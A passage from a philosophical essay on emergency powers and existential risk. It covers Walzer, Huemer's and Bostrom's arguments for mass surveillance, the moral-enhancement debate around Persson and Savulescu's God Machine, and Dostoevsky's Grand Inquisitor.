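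Prozorov, in *A Farewell to Homo Sacer?*, criticises Agamben for merging many different emergencies into one and treating the result as the basis of all politics. The differences between them are important. Italy declared a state of emergency in January 2020 and ended it in March 2022. Hungary's parliament let its government rule by decree in March 2020 without setting an end date, and in 2022 the government declared a new emergency because of the war in Ukraine. Anyone who treats all emergency rule as the same has no basis for objecting more strongly to Hungary's than to Italy's.

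### Walzer and the limits of an exception

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer asked whether Britain could justify bombing German cities to kill civilians. He believed that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. In a later essay he described it as a danger to a community's deepest values and its collective survival. He thought a Nazi victory was such a danger, and that for a time Britain may have had no other way to fight back. He argued that those who ordered the bombing would still bear some guilt.

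*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises the question of whether an enemy could make the same appeal. If every nation facing destruction may kill civilians, the rule against killing them will disappear when people need it most. Human extinction would threaten all nations together, so they wouldn't be invoking it against one another. However, any government could claim to be acting for humanity, and that claim would be harder to check than one about an army at the border. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's doctrine partly because its limits are so tight. Emergency powers that take away liberty need similar limits.

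**Imminence.** Lazar and Wallace think that emergency powers are only for dangers that are urgent, sudden and temporary. Climate change is urgent, but they say there is still time to pass laws about it. Mittiga replies by imagining an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth near the end of the century. People can deflect it only if they start now and work for decades. He thinks this would obviously be an emergency, although neither sudden nor brief. He is right that people would have to act at once. But a parliament with decades of work ahead of it can debate the budget, levy a tax and hold several elections, so a long-term danger can require an enormous effort without rule by decree.

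**Necessity.** Knowing what to do is much harder if parliament has time to act and refuses. Lazar and Wallace distinguish between what a democracy can't do and what it won't do, and argue that using emergency powers to get round a reluctant public rejects democracy. Mittiga also accepts strict conditions: there must be no other effective means available, the powers must have a reasonable chance of ending the emergency, and they must go no further than it requires. If voters kept rejecting the asteroid programme until only a year remained, a president who launched the rocket without permission would probably satisfy these conditions, but one who also closed the newspapers would not. The launch would also be over in a day, whereas changing how a country produces energy and food takes decades of cooperation from its people.

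**Duration.** Walzer thought that Britain's emergency had passed long before the war ended, and that most of the German civilians who died in the raids were killed without moral justification. Britain had the bombers and kept using them out of habit after the original reason was gone. Lazar and Wallace describe a similar pattern in Germany's Weimar Republic, whose presidents governed by emergency decree so often that it came to seem normal. The day after the Reichstag fire of 27 February 1933, the Nazis obtained a decree suspending basic liberties, which remained in force until 1945. If emergency powers lapse on a fixed date unless renewed by a vote, the government at least has to argue its case again.

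Lazar and Wallace explain that in a constitutional democracy, the government may act first in an emergency, but the legislature, the courts and eventually the voters judge its actions afterwards. Mittiga quotes Kateb's remark that Abraham Lincoln destroyed the American constitution "temporarily to save it". Lincoln suspended prisoners' right to challenge their detention, but he also held the 1864 election during the civil war, even though he had privately expected to lose. Such review can fail. The Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944, when judges were as afraid as everyone else of being wrong about the danger.

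Limits like these make a temporary guardian much more likely to step down, and the chance that it would stay for good mattered most in the earlier model. These limits work best when the danger is temporary. Wars and epidemics end, but if people discover an easy way to kill everyone, they will probably not forget it. A government that treated such knowledge as an emergency would never have a reason to give up its powers. It would do better to propose a permanent law and let people keep the power to repeal it. The villagers of Törbel, for example, lived for centuries under a limit on their cows that they had set themselves.

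## Mass surveillance against technologies that anyone could use to kill everyone

In his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the astronomer Martin Rees worried about "a fanatic or a weirdo" with the mindset of someone who writes computer viruses and the means to make biological ones. He asked whether society could protect itself from such people without sacrificing its diversity and individualism, and expected the problem to arrive within ten to twenty years. Eighteen years later, no lone attacker has killed on that scale. But if someone invented a technology that let anyone kill everyone, governments might have to watch all of us for as long as the technology existed.

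### Huemer's argument

Huemer is a libertarian philosopher who thinks political freedom has so far been an almost unmitigated good. "The Case for Tyranny" presents an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer. It goes roughly like this:

1. As technology advances, people can produce larger effects with less money, effort and skill.
2. Almost any technology that can do great good can also do great harm.
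3. So if technology keeps advancing, one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.
4. People vary so much that at least one person among billions will want to do it.
5. So humanity will destroy itself unless something stops every such person in time.

His example is a cheap device that lets a beginner redesign living things. One owner might use it to make an adorable, long-lived kitten, and another to make a virus as contagious as COVID-19 and as deadly as AIDS.

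Huemer considers a state that monitors everyone closely at all times, especially government officials, so that others can step in when someone starts trying to destroy the world. Despite his title, he isn't defending concentration camps or a ban on criticising the government. He ends by asking his readers for a better idea.

He also explains why even a small risk matters. He estimates that there could be 100 trillion future lives, assuming that humanity lasts another million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction therefore carries an expected loss of 100 million lives.

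The first two steps describe the history of technology fairly well, but the third doesn't follow from them. A technology can become cheaper and more powerful while remaining hard to misuse. Huemer mentions that terrorists turned airliners into weapons in 2001, but airlines then fitted cockpit doors that hijackers can't easily break down. It may also be far harder to kill the last thousand people, on remote islands or in submarines, than the first billion.

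### How rare the killers would have to be

Suppose the technology exists, and each of 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it to kill everyone. On average, eight people would do so each year. The chance that nobody does is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000, or about 0.03%. On these assumptions, Huemer was right to tell a reader he was nearly certain that humanity would be gone within a year.

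The table shows how various measures would change the odds:

| Situation | Chance of surviving a year | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| Half as many people want to do it | 1.8% | Practically zero |
| A thousand times fewer people want to do it | 99.2% | 45% |
| Police stop 99% of attempts | 92% | 0.03% |
| Police stop 99.99% of attempts | 99.9% | 92% |
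| Only 8,000 people have access | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

A police force that stopped 99 attackers out of 100 would be extremely good, but a century with it would still be as dangerous as a single year without it. It could miss no more than about one attempt in 80,000 to bring the risk down to 1% per century. If the technology were this dangerous, moderate surveillance would take away people's privacy and still not save them. Changing people's characters instead of watching them would also have to work almost perfectly.

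Restricting access does best in the table, but the people who keep access may not be typical. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Surveillance on this scale would also cause many false alarms. If a system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, it would flag 8 million people while searching for eight would-be attackers.

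Nobody knows the real probabilities. Some people do want to cause mass death, as Huemer says, but even a group with money and trained scientists has found it difficult. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died.

### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back once we have drawn it. We haven't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

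As an example of a black ball, he imagines that people could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. But the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret.

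The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Today's world is in that condition because states can't reliably prevent people from breaking the law, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

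"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Nearly 7 billion people could survive such a disaster, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity were never at risk of extinction. Bostrom defines a separate version for existential catastrophe but mostly discusses the weaker one. He thinks the threat of devastation is enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

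He distinguishes four ways in which technology could devastate the world:

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| A powerful state gains by attacking first | Weapons that can destroy an enemy's whole nuclear arsenal | Global governance |
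| A great many people each do a little damage | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance, with ordinary penalties for polluters |
| People misjudge the safety of a new technology | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, although the danger may stay hidden |

Mass surveillance is the main remedy for only one of these dangers. It might make wars between states worse, because governments that control their people well are better at conscripting and taxing them.

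To prevent individuals from causing mass destruction, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. If an AI system detects something suspicious, it alerts an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's output. All countries would need something similar, because a single use of the worst kind of virus could kill billions. A state that refused, perhaps to protect its citizens' right to privacy, would put everyone else in danger.

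### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He says the hypothesis gives us a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He declines to judge whether this reason outweighs the objections.

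He does list several of the objections. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. People who know that everything they do is being recorded may become cautious and conventional. And if a bad ideology took hold in a world government, it could end political progress for good, because nobody would be allowed to try anything else.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* calls surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that critics often misread him in this way. However, Bostrom tells policymakers in a summary box that a general ability to deal with such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and a minister who read only the box could easily miss his caveats.

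Bostrom also argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before giving up any privacy could leave too little time, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before the attack. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, which he admits would be a kind of "turnkey totalitarianism". To make it safer, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before it can operate.

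If a small group could switch on everyone's cameras at will, it would dominate everyone even while the cameras were off and took away no one's options. Requiring several parties to agree before the cameras could be switched on would reduce this danger, provided the parties were really independent and citizens could replace them.

### Restrictions and defences

One alternative to watching everyone is to control the few technologies that could kill millions. This has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, which only nine states have. Huemer thinks it may fail when there are many more such technologies, because nobody can foresee every way to destroy the world.

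This is also a problem for surveillance, because people can't watch for an attack if nobody knows what it would look like. A scientist who alters a virus to develop a vaccine may take many of the same steps as one who wants to start a plague. An official could ask her what she was doing, but he would need to know a good deal of biology to tell whether she was lying.

Some restrictions on biology need not affect most people. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Laboratories could also check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous materials. He warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers and might work only for a while. The measures would be useless once anyone could make the weapon from household materials.

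Cremer and Kemp would like governments to ban or delay more technologies. They point out that the United States tried to use rainmaking as a weapon in the Vietnam War, and that a 1976 treaty seems to have discouraged further research. Bostrom agrees that people should avoid particularly dangerous lines of research, but considers it unrealistic and ruinously expensive to stop invention altogether. Rainmaking was probably easier to give up than gene editing would be, because it was of little use to armies and no patients depended on it.

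Defences are another option. Huemer doubts they can keep up, because it is usually cheaper to destroy things than to protect them. During the Cold War, he says, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence system, the United States would build more missiles. But offence isn't always cheaper. Air filters can remove a virus nobody has ever seen, and using them requires no loss of privacy. However, filters wouldn't protect a family that ate infected food, or anyone outdoors when the attack began.

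### Who would know enough to rule?

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave one of the best-known arguments against handing such decisions to a permanent elite. In an essay drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he explains that these guardians would need technical knowledge, moral knowledge and virtue, by which he means the ability and the will to pursue the public good. Someone can be an expert on missiles without knowing how many deaths a country should risk to remain independent, and no one is an expert on every subject a government handles. Dahl returned to the subject in *Democracy and Its Critics* (Dahl, 1989).

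Dahl accepted that people may delegate decisions to experts, as a patient does with a surgeon. But a patient chooses her surgeon and can refuse the operation, whereas nobody could refuse a permanent guardian.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills needed to govern. That is surely true, but someone still has to identify them. Shaveko attributes to Dahl arguments such as that only the people themselves can decide who counts as an elite, and that even rulers who knew what was right would not do it unless the people controlled them.

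Dahl's argument is weaker against a guardian with a very narrow job. It takes little moral knowledge to see that nobody should release a plague, and Bostrom has in mind only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But the hard questions are about suspects and borderline cases. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A guardian could know that plagues are bad and still not know whether that would be justified.

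Cremer and Kemp want the public to answer such questions. They propose that policies for reducing risk go through deliberative assemblies and then need the approval of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than small elites and that voters tend to reject extreme measures.

They also doubt that governments use emergency powers well. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. They see little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They point out that the armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states that create many of the dangers often also control the surveillance.

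Huemer accepts that governments are dangerous. But he told a reader that humanity would last many times longer if only the largest governments could destroy it than if everyone could, because hardly any large group wants to die. This seems right about deliberate destruction, although governments can also cause a catastrophe by accident.

Under democratic control, a public debate about a new weapon might teach people how to make it. This problem is less serious than it sounds, since a jury can convict a bomb-maker without learning to build the bomb. Voters could also approve very harsh measures. If a majority voted to jail a hundred innocent people for every plotter, the innocent people would still have a legitimate complaint.

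Supporters of surveillance might also want to stop voters from ever ending it, since in the worked case a single year without it would probably kill everyone, but that would turn a policy into guardianship. Voters could also repeal the law against murder, yet no country has abolished elections to prevent this. If the danger of ending surveillance were as obvious as the danger of legalizing murder, most people would want to keep it. They would be more likely to end it if they doubted the danger, and then the government ought to have to convince them.

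### Could a surveillance state last?

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that attempts to prevent a catastrophe could cause a worse one. On Econlib he describes a scenario in which exaggerated fears of doomsday lead to a world government, which then becomes totalitarian. He thinks people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". He also writes that twentieth-century history shows "moderation and inaction are underrated", because countries that waged total war on poverty often starved, while many that did nothing about it became rich.

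That is a good reason to be suspicious of people who demand power in a crisis. But a country that does too little about poverty can try something else later, which is impossible after an extinction.

Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government depends heavily on whether countries unite. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he lowers it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one is left. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for The Volokh Conspiracy, guesses that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%". These are all guesses, but Caplan's 25% is well above the limit of about 9% beyond which temporary guardianship isn't worthwhile for someone who gives an unfree future no value.

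Somin also points out in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* that people who dislike a national government can sometimes leave, but nobody could leave a world government. International inspectors already visit nuclear plants in independent states, so countries might be able to monitor dangerous technology without a world government. But such arrangements have gaps. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

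Surveillance alone has not kept regimes in power. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informants in a country of 16 million people. That October, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the regime still needed men willing to shoot, and it could no longer count on Soviet help.

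In its overview *Stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours explains that a regime could become permanent only by dominating much of the world and then eliminating foreign rivals, resistance at home and social change. No totalitarian state has come close, but 80,000 Hours sees some chance that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make it possible. AI can listen to conversations that the Stasi had no time for. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that it could also replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Machines might not have hesitated, as East German security forces did, to crush the 1989 protests in Leipzig.

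Some evidence suggests that AI already helps authoritarian governments. In a 2023 paper, *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology reduced later unrest. This shows that AI can make protests less common, but not that a regime can last for centuries.

*Does AI Make Totalitarianism More Likely?* (demonstrandom, 2026) places AI in a long line of inventions that helped states monitor and control people, and mentions how the Nazis saturated daily life with radio. Other countries still defeated the Nazis, but a world government would not face that danger.

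### How much depends on the value of survival

Most of the dispute about mass surveillance is about facts, but some of it is about values:

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Will one person ever be able to kill everyone? | Biology and engineering |
| Will someone try? | Human psychology |
| Would restrictions and defences be enough? | Technology and politics |
| Could citizens keep control of the surveillance? | Institutions and technology |
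| How much liberty is a small reduction in risk worth? | Partly how much future generations count |
| Is life under permanent surveillance worth preserving? | Mainly what makes survival valuable |

If the danger were as great as in the worked case, people would not need to care about future generations to accept surveillance. Without it, everyone would probably be dead within a year, losing their privacy and liberty anyway. Schmidt's claim that reducing catastrophic risk usually protects the freedom of people alive now would be true even of requiring everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

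Values make more difference to the case for surveillance when the risk of extinction is small. A one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if we count only people now alive. On Huemer's figures, counting future lives adds 100 million to that loss, which makes the case much stronger.

But surveillance might have to continue for as long as people know how to make the weapon, so future generations would also lose their privacy. One of Huemer's readers pointed out that if tyranny made each life half as good, the loss over 100 trillion future lives would be equivalent to losing 50 trillion of them. Even if permanent surveillance made each life only 1% worse, the loss would be equivalent to a trillion lives. Surveillance would then be worth accepting only if it raised humanity's chance of having that future by more than one percentage point. This threshold is the same for a future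 of any size, because a larger population increases both the benefit of survival and the total harm from surveillance.

That calculation suits someone who values survival for the good lives it makes possible. Someone who values survival as a means to non-domination would care less about the number of cameras than about who controls them. Citizens could vote for extensive surveillance and remain free in this sense, as long as they could end it.

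People who value humanity for its own sake have an alternative to mass surveillance. A few thousand volunteers could live in isolated refuges with enough supplies and skills to rebuild civilisation after a plague. If the refuges worked, the species would survive, but the billions of people outside would be unprotected and would still have a good reason to want someone to stop the attacker.

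## Moral enhancement and the freedom to do wrong

Surveillance is meant to catch people who want to cause a catastrophe before they can. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have suggested changing people so that fewer of them want to cause one. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality is too weak for the power technology has given us, and that drugs or genetic changes may be needed to strengthen it. Critics object that people can't be good unless they are free to do wrong.

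### Old instincts and new weapons

For most of history, people lived in small groups and could help or harm only those nearby. Persson and Savulescu think our moral feelings evolved for that life. We care a good deal about family and friends, less about strangers, and very little about people who will live centuries from now. Like Huemer, they argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that it is easier to harm than to benefit. They add that people can now wipe out life on Earth, and that moral education alone will probably not stop them from doing so.

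They want to prevent what they call "ultimate harm". *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (Rakić and Ćirković, 2016) notes that they define it as an event or series of events that makes worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. Both extinction and permanent misery would be ultimate harm, so they are not trying to preserve human life regardless of its quality. Whether the guarded world would count as ultimate harm depends on whether its contented but unfree subjects have worthwhile lives.

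Savulescu and Persson review the evidence that drugs can affect moral behaviour in "Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine" (2012), which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. In one experiment, players could send money to a partner, who received triple the amount and chose how much to return. Players who had inhaled the hormone oxytocin sent more, but a much larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect. Savulescu and Persson also report that oxytocin can make people favour their own group. In a study of imagined dilemmas, people who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own. Because of this kind of favouritism, a drug that made soldiers more loyal to one another might make a war worse.

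Suppose, though, that a better drug existed. Their example is John, a mathematics professor at Oxford who looks away whenever he passes a beggar outside his college. After he starts taking a pill that helps him imagine other people's suffering, he decides to give her an apple rather than money, which he thinks she would spend unwisely. He made the decision himself, and it seems wrong to call him less free than before.

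In 2008, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because those who most need it are the least likely to take it. According to Rakić and Ćirković, Persson and Savulescu have since stopped taking a firm position on compulsion.

### The God Machine

The 2012 article also contains a thought experiment set in 2050. Scientists have altered people's genes so that outside devices can read and control individual neurons. A computer called the God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds.

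The machine ignores small lies and infidelities, and intervenes only when someone intends to do something like murder or rape and is certain to go through with it. The would-be murderer then changes his mind. He notices no interference, only a revulsion at the thought of killing an innocent person, which he attributes to his moral education. People know that the machine exists but not how often it acts. It seldom has to, because moral enhancement has made most people too kind and fair to attempt such crimes.

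The God Machine blocks bad acts without improving anyone's motives, so it is not a form of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, accept that it takes away the freedom and the ability to commit grave wrongs. People can still do good, and they can also steal small sums or cheat on their taxes. In the thought experiment, those who want complete freedom take extra moral training until they have no evil intentions left to block. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, questions whether this would make them completely free, since murder would remain impossible for them even if they wanted to commit it.

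Savulescu and Persson think the loss of freedom is justified. Freedom is one value among several, and the law already forbids serious crimes under threat of punishment. In their view, it is better for a man to change his mind about a murder than to commit it and spend his life in prison. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as saying that any loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". They still count interference with freedom as bad in itself, so the machine does not prevent minor wrongs.

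The comparison with law leaves out the fact that people can break a law, and sometimes should. In the story, the machine itself settles a dispute about which acts to prevent by choosing those that would have led to prison. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, people could go to prison for helping someone escape from slavery. Following the machine's rule, a God Machine at that time would have changed the minds of everyone who intended to help.

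### Harris and the freedom to fall

The British philosopher John Harris takes his best-known objection to moral enhancement from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks the ability to do right has no moral worth in someone who could not do wrong. He isn't against making people better. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) argues that the reliable methods are upbringing, education and perhaps technologies that improve thinking in general. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) adds that a good person chooses for a reason not to do evil, rather than merely happening not to do it.

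Douglas (2013) points out in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that Milton's line is less of a problem for enhancement than it looks. If the line means that people already behave well enough, it is false. If it means only that they are capable of behaving well, they may still need help. Persson and Savulescu also deny that stronger sympathy would replace reasoning. Sympathy is a response to something, such as another person's pain, so a drug that stopped people from noticing the pain could not increase their sympathy for it.

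To defend the God Machine, Persson and Savulescu borrow an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mechanism in your brain would stop you from deciding to do wrong. It never operates, because you decide to do the right thing for your own reasons. You could not have decided otherwise, but you seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Harris compares this to sitting in a room without knowing that it is locked, and says you are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but reply that if you want to stay, you stay freely.

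People in the God Machine's world, however, know about the lock. Young doubts that they could deserve praise for not committing murder, since they know it is impossible. That may be right, but the loss would be small. Few of us expect praise for not murdering anyone, and people would still have plenty of chances to be generous or to keep a difficult promise.

Harris also says that people would be unable to learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that they could learn from lesser ones. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents tormenting their little girl and asks why anyone should learn about good and evil if it takes such suffering. Their answer is powerful when the wrong is torture or mass murder. Anyone who sides with Harris has to explain why the freedom to do wrong matters more than people behaving morally, a problem that Pugh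 (2017) raises in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*.

Harris has a stronger argument about the original purpose of moral enhancement. In *Moral Blindness*, he complains that Persson and Savulescu now distinguish enhancement from the God Machine, although they first wanted enhancement to ensure that nobody would choose a catastrophe. John's pill can't guarantee that he won't do wrong, because it leaves him free to do so. The God Machine can, but only by taking that freedom away. The examples that make enhancement seem harmless therefore wouldn't make humanity safe.

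### The survival-at-any-cost bias

The Serbian philosopher Vojin Rakić agrees with Persson and Savulescu that people often know what is right and fail to do it, and that better thinking alone won't solve this. But in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), he proposes that moral enhancement should be voluntary. With the astronomer Milan Ćirković, he argues that freedom is an essential part of being human, so taking it away to save humanity already does some of the harm it is meant to prevent. If humanity lost its humanness in order to survive, Rakić and Ćirković write, "such survival would become an oxymoron". Rakić calls the failure to see this the survival-at-any-cost bias.

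This makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition, since a prisoner does not stop being human. They also say that totalitarianism does less dramatic harm than extinction, which suggests that a person forced to choose between the two should choose totalitarianism. They answer that such a repugnant choice should make us look for a third option, which is good advice as long as one exists.

It is also unclear whether Persson and Savulescu have this bias. Their God Machine prevents individual murders and rapes, which don't threaten the species, and they defend it for the sake of the victims. The charge applies better to the 2008 proposal to make everyone take a drug because a few people might destroy the world.

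Rakić and Ćirković want enhancement to give people a longer view of the future and more respect for one another's liberty. It would eventually produce "post-persons", who reliably do what they believe is right. Rakić and Ćirković think post-persons would be unlikely to wipe out ordinary humans, but that if post-persons decided this was justified, they would be right, because they make better moral judgments than we do.

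That inference is weak. A chess grandmaster judges positions better than a beginner but still makes mistakes, and mistakenly ending humanity would be irreversible. The inference also shows that Rakić and Ćirković do not simply rank freedom above survival. They would let better judges end humanity without its consent, so they seem to put moral goodness above both.

### One person who refuses

If one person can cause ultimate harm, a voluntary scheme is weak because would-be killers may refuse to take part. Suppose 99% of people take a perfect drug, but only one in ten would-be killers does. The number of would-be killers then falls by only a tenth. In the earlier case where eight people a year would destroy the world, this raises humanity's chance of surviving the year from 0.03% to about 0.07%.

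Rakić concedes in *The Choice Between Moral Enhancement and Ultimate Harm* that a few psychopaths would be enough to cause ultimate harm and that the risk will never be zero. He claims only that enhancement could help to keep it low. Compulsory enhancement might not do much better, because a drug that everyone took but failed on one person in a hundred would be no safer than a police force that missed one attacker in a hundred. Enhancement would have to be almost as reliable as the God Machine to make humanity safe from lone killers.

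Voluntary enhancement could do much more about dangers that require cooperation. Suppose a plot needs ten people, and half the population has taken a drug that would make them refuse to join. If the plotters recruited at random, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in a thousand. This exaggerates the benefit, since real plotters choose their accomplices carefully. Still, it is harder to start a war or hide a weapons programme when many of the people involved have scruples. Voters who cared more about the long term might also accept a carbon tax. Governments could make enhancement a condition of working with dangerous viruses, which would be milder than compelling everyone because people could choose other work.

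Nuclear deterrence is an awkward exception. If moral enhancement made all of a country's officers too kind to launch its missiles, the country would lose its deterrent, so each side would have a reason to wait for the other to enhance its officers first.

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that changing people's moral emotions directly bypasses their reasoning and makes them passive recipients, even if they agreed to it. But someone who takes a pill to control her temper after years of regretting it has reasoned about who she wants to be. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow accepts that people may change themselves this way and is much more worried about what they might do to others. He asks why people who can't handle their existing technologies should be trusted with one that alters motives, which an authoritarian government could use to make its subjects docile.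 A society with institutions strong enough to prevent this might not need moral enhancement at all.

Rakić prefers a liberal "singleton", a single authority over the whole world. By his definition, it must permanently prevent all threats to its authority, including internal ones. Citizens might still be able to vote out its officials, but a liberal should worry about what would happen if they wanted to abolish the authority itself.

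### Four versions of the machine

Changing one feature of the God Machine at a time helps to show what is wrong with it. Suppose first that it blocks only mass murder. People can still lie, steal and even kill a rival, so they keep nearly all of what Harris calls the freedom to fall, and nobody has a right to commit mass murder. Hardly anyone would object to a lock on a laboratory door that prevented the same crime. Unlike the lock, the machine reads and changes people's minds, and leaves them with a false belief about why they changed their minds.

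Sparrow argues that the machine dominates people even while it is idle, as a kind master dominates a slave, because the same technique could control any of their other motives. This objection would not apply to a mechanism that could never be put to any other use, such as a harmless gene that made people faint whenever they tried to release a plague. Some people might still resent having the gene, but it would give nobody power over them.

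Harris's objection is strongest if the machine blocks every wrong. It would then have to class abortion, blasphemy and eating meat as wrong or permissible, and people who disagreed could never act on their view or persuade others by example. People would also have nothing to apologise for and little to forgive.

A machine that people may leave is much easier to accept. Savulescu and Persson compare joining it to Ulysses ordering his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The machine could stop anyone who wanted to leave in order to commit murder, but it could not stop someone who left for innocent reasons and later became murderous. Requiring a year's notice might give a fit of rage time to pass, but it would not prevent those later murders either.

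Finally, suppose one generation votes unanimously to connect all its descendants for ever. Their grandchildren have not consented. In the article that Vagena translated, children may disconnect when they grow up. Persson and Savulescu later imagine an elected assembly that reviews borderline cases, but they put some acts on a permanent black list and others on a permanent white list. The machine would stop members from changing either list. Few people would want to take the torture of innocents off the black list, but later generations would also be stuck with the founders' view of who is innocent.

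The table shows how each machine looks to people who value survival for different reasons, assuming that it works and that there is no milder way to prevent the same disaster:

| Machine | Survival as an unconditional end | Survival as a means to having options | Survival as a means to non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only mass murder | Accept | Accept | Reject if anyone could extend its powers |
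| Blocks every wrong | No better than the first, unless small wrongs also endanger humanity | Worse than the first, because it closes far more options | Reject |
| Lets people leave | Accept, but it protects too little | Accept, but it protects too little | Accept |
| Binds all descendants | Accept | Accept if it blocks only grave wrongs | Reject |

Even someone who values only survival has no reason to want a machine that stops people from lying to their spouses. Someone who values survival as a means to having options can welcome a machine that prevents only murder, since murder takes away all of the victim's options.

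Someone who cares about non-domination usually tolerates a guardian in the hope that it will fall one day. Under the God Machine, that hope would be very faint. The Stasi arrested dissidents and secretly sabotaged their careers and relationships to make them give up. The God Machine could make dissidents lose interest in rebelling, and they would think they had changed their own minds.

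## Utopias and benevolent machine guardians

Writers who imagine a benevolent ruler usually let him succeed. The people have enough to eat, the wars have ended and nobody overthrows the government. These stories are useful thought experiments because a reader who still objects can't be objecting to the ruler's failure. But a novelist may combine several wrongs in one society, or make it ugly in ways unrelated to who rules it, so it helps to change one detail at a time and see whether the objection remains.

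### The Grand Inquisitor's lie

In *The Grand Inquisitor*, a chapter of Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan tells his brother a story in which Christ returns to sixteenth-century Seville and raises a dead child. The old cardinal who runs the Inquisition has him arrested, then visits his cell at night to defend his own rule. The cardinal thinks people find nothing harder to bear than freedom. He says they will never share bread fairly while they are free, so they will cry "Enslave, but feed us!" He also predicts that if they go on thinking and inventing for themselves, some will destroy themselves and others one another, until the rest beg the Church to save them.

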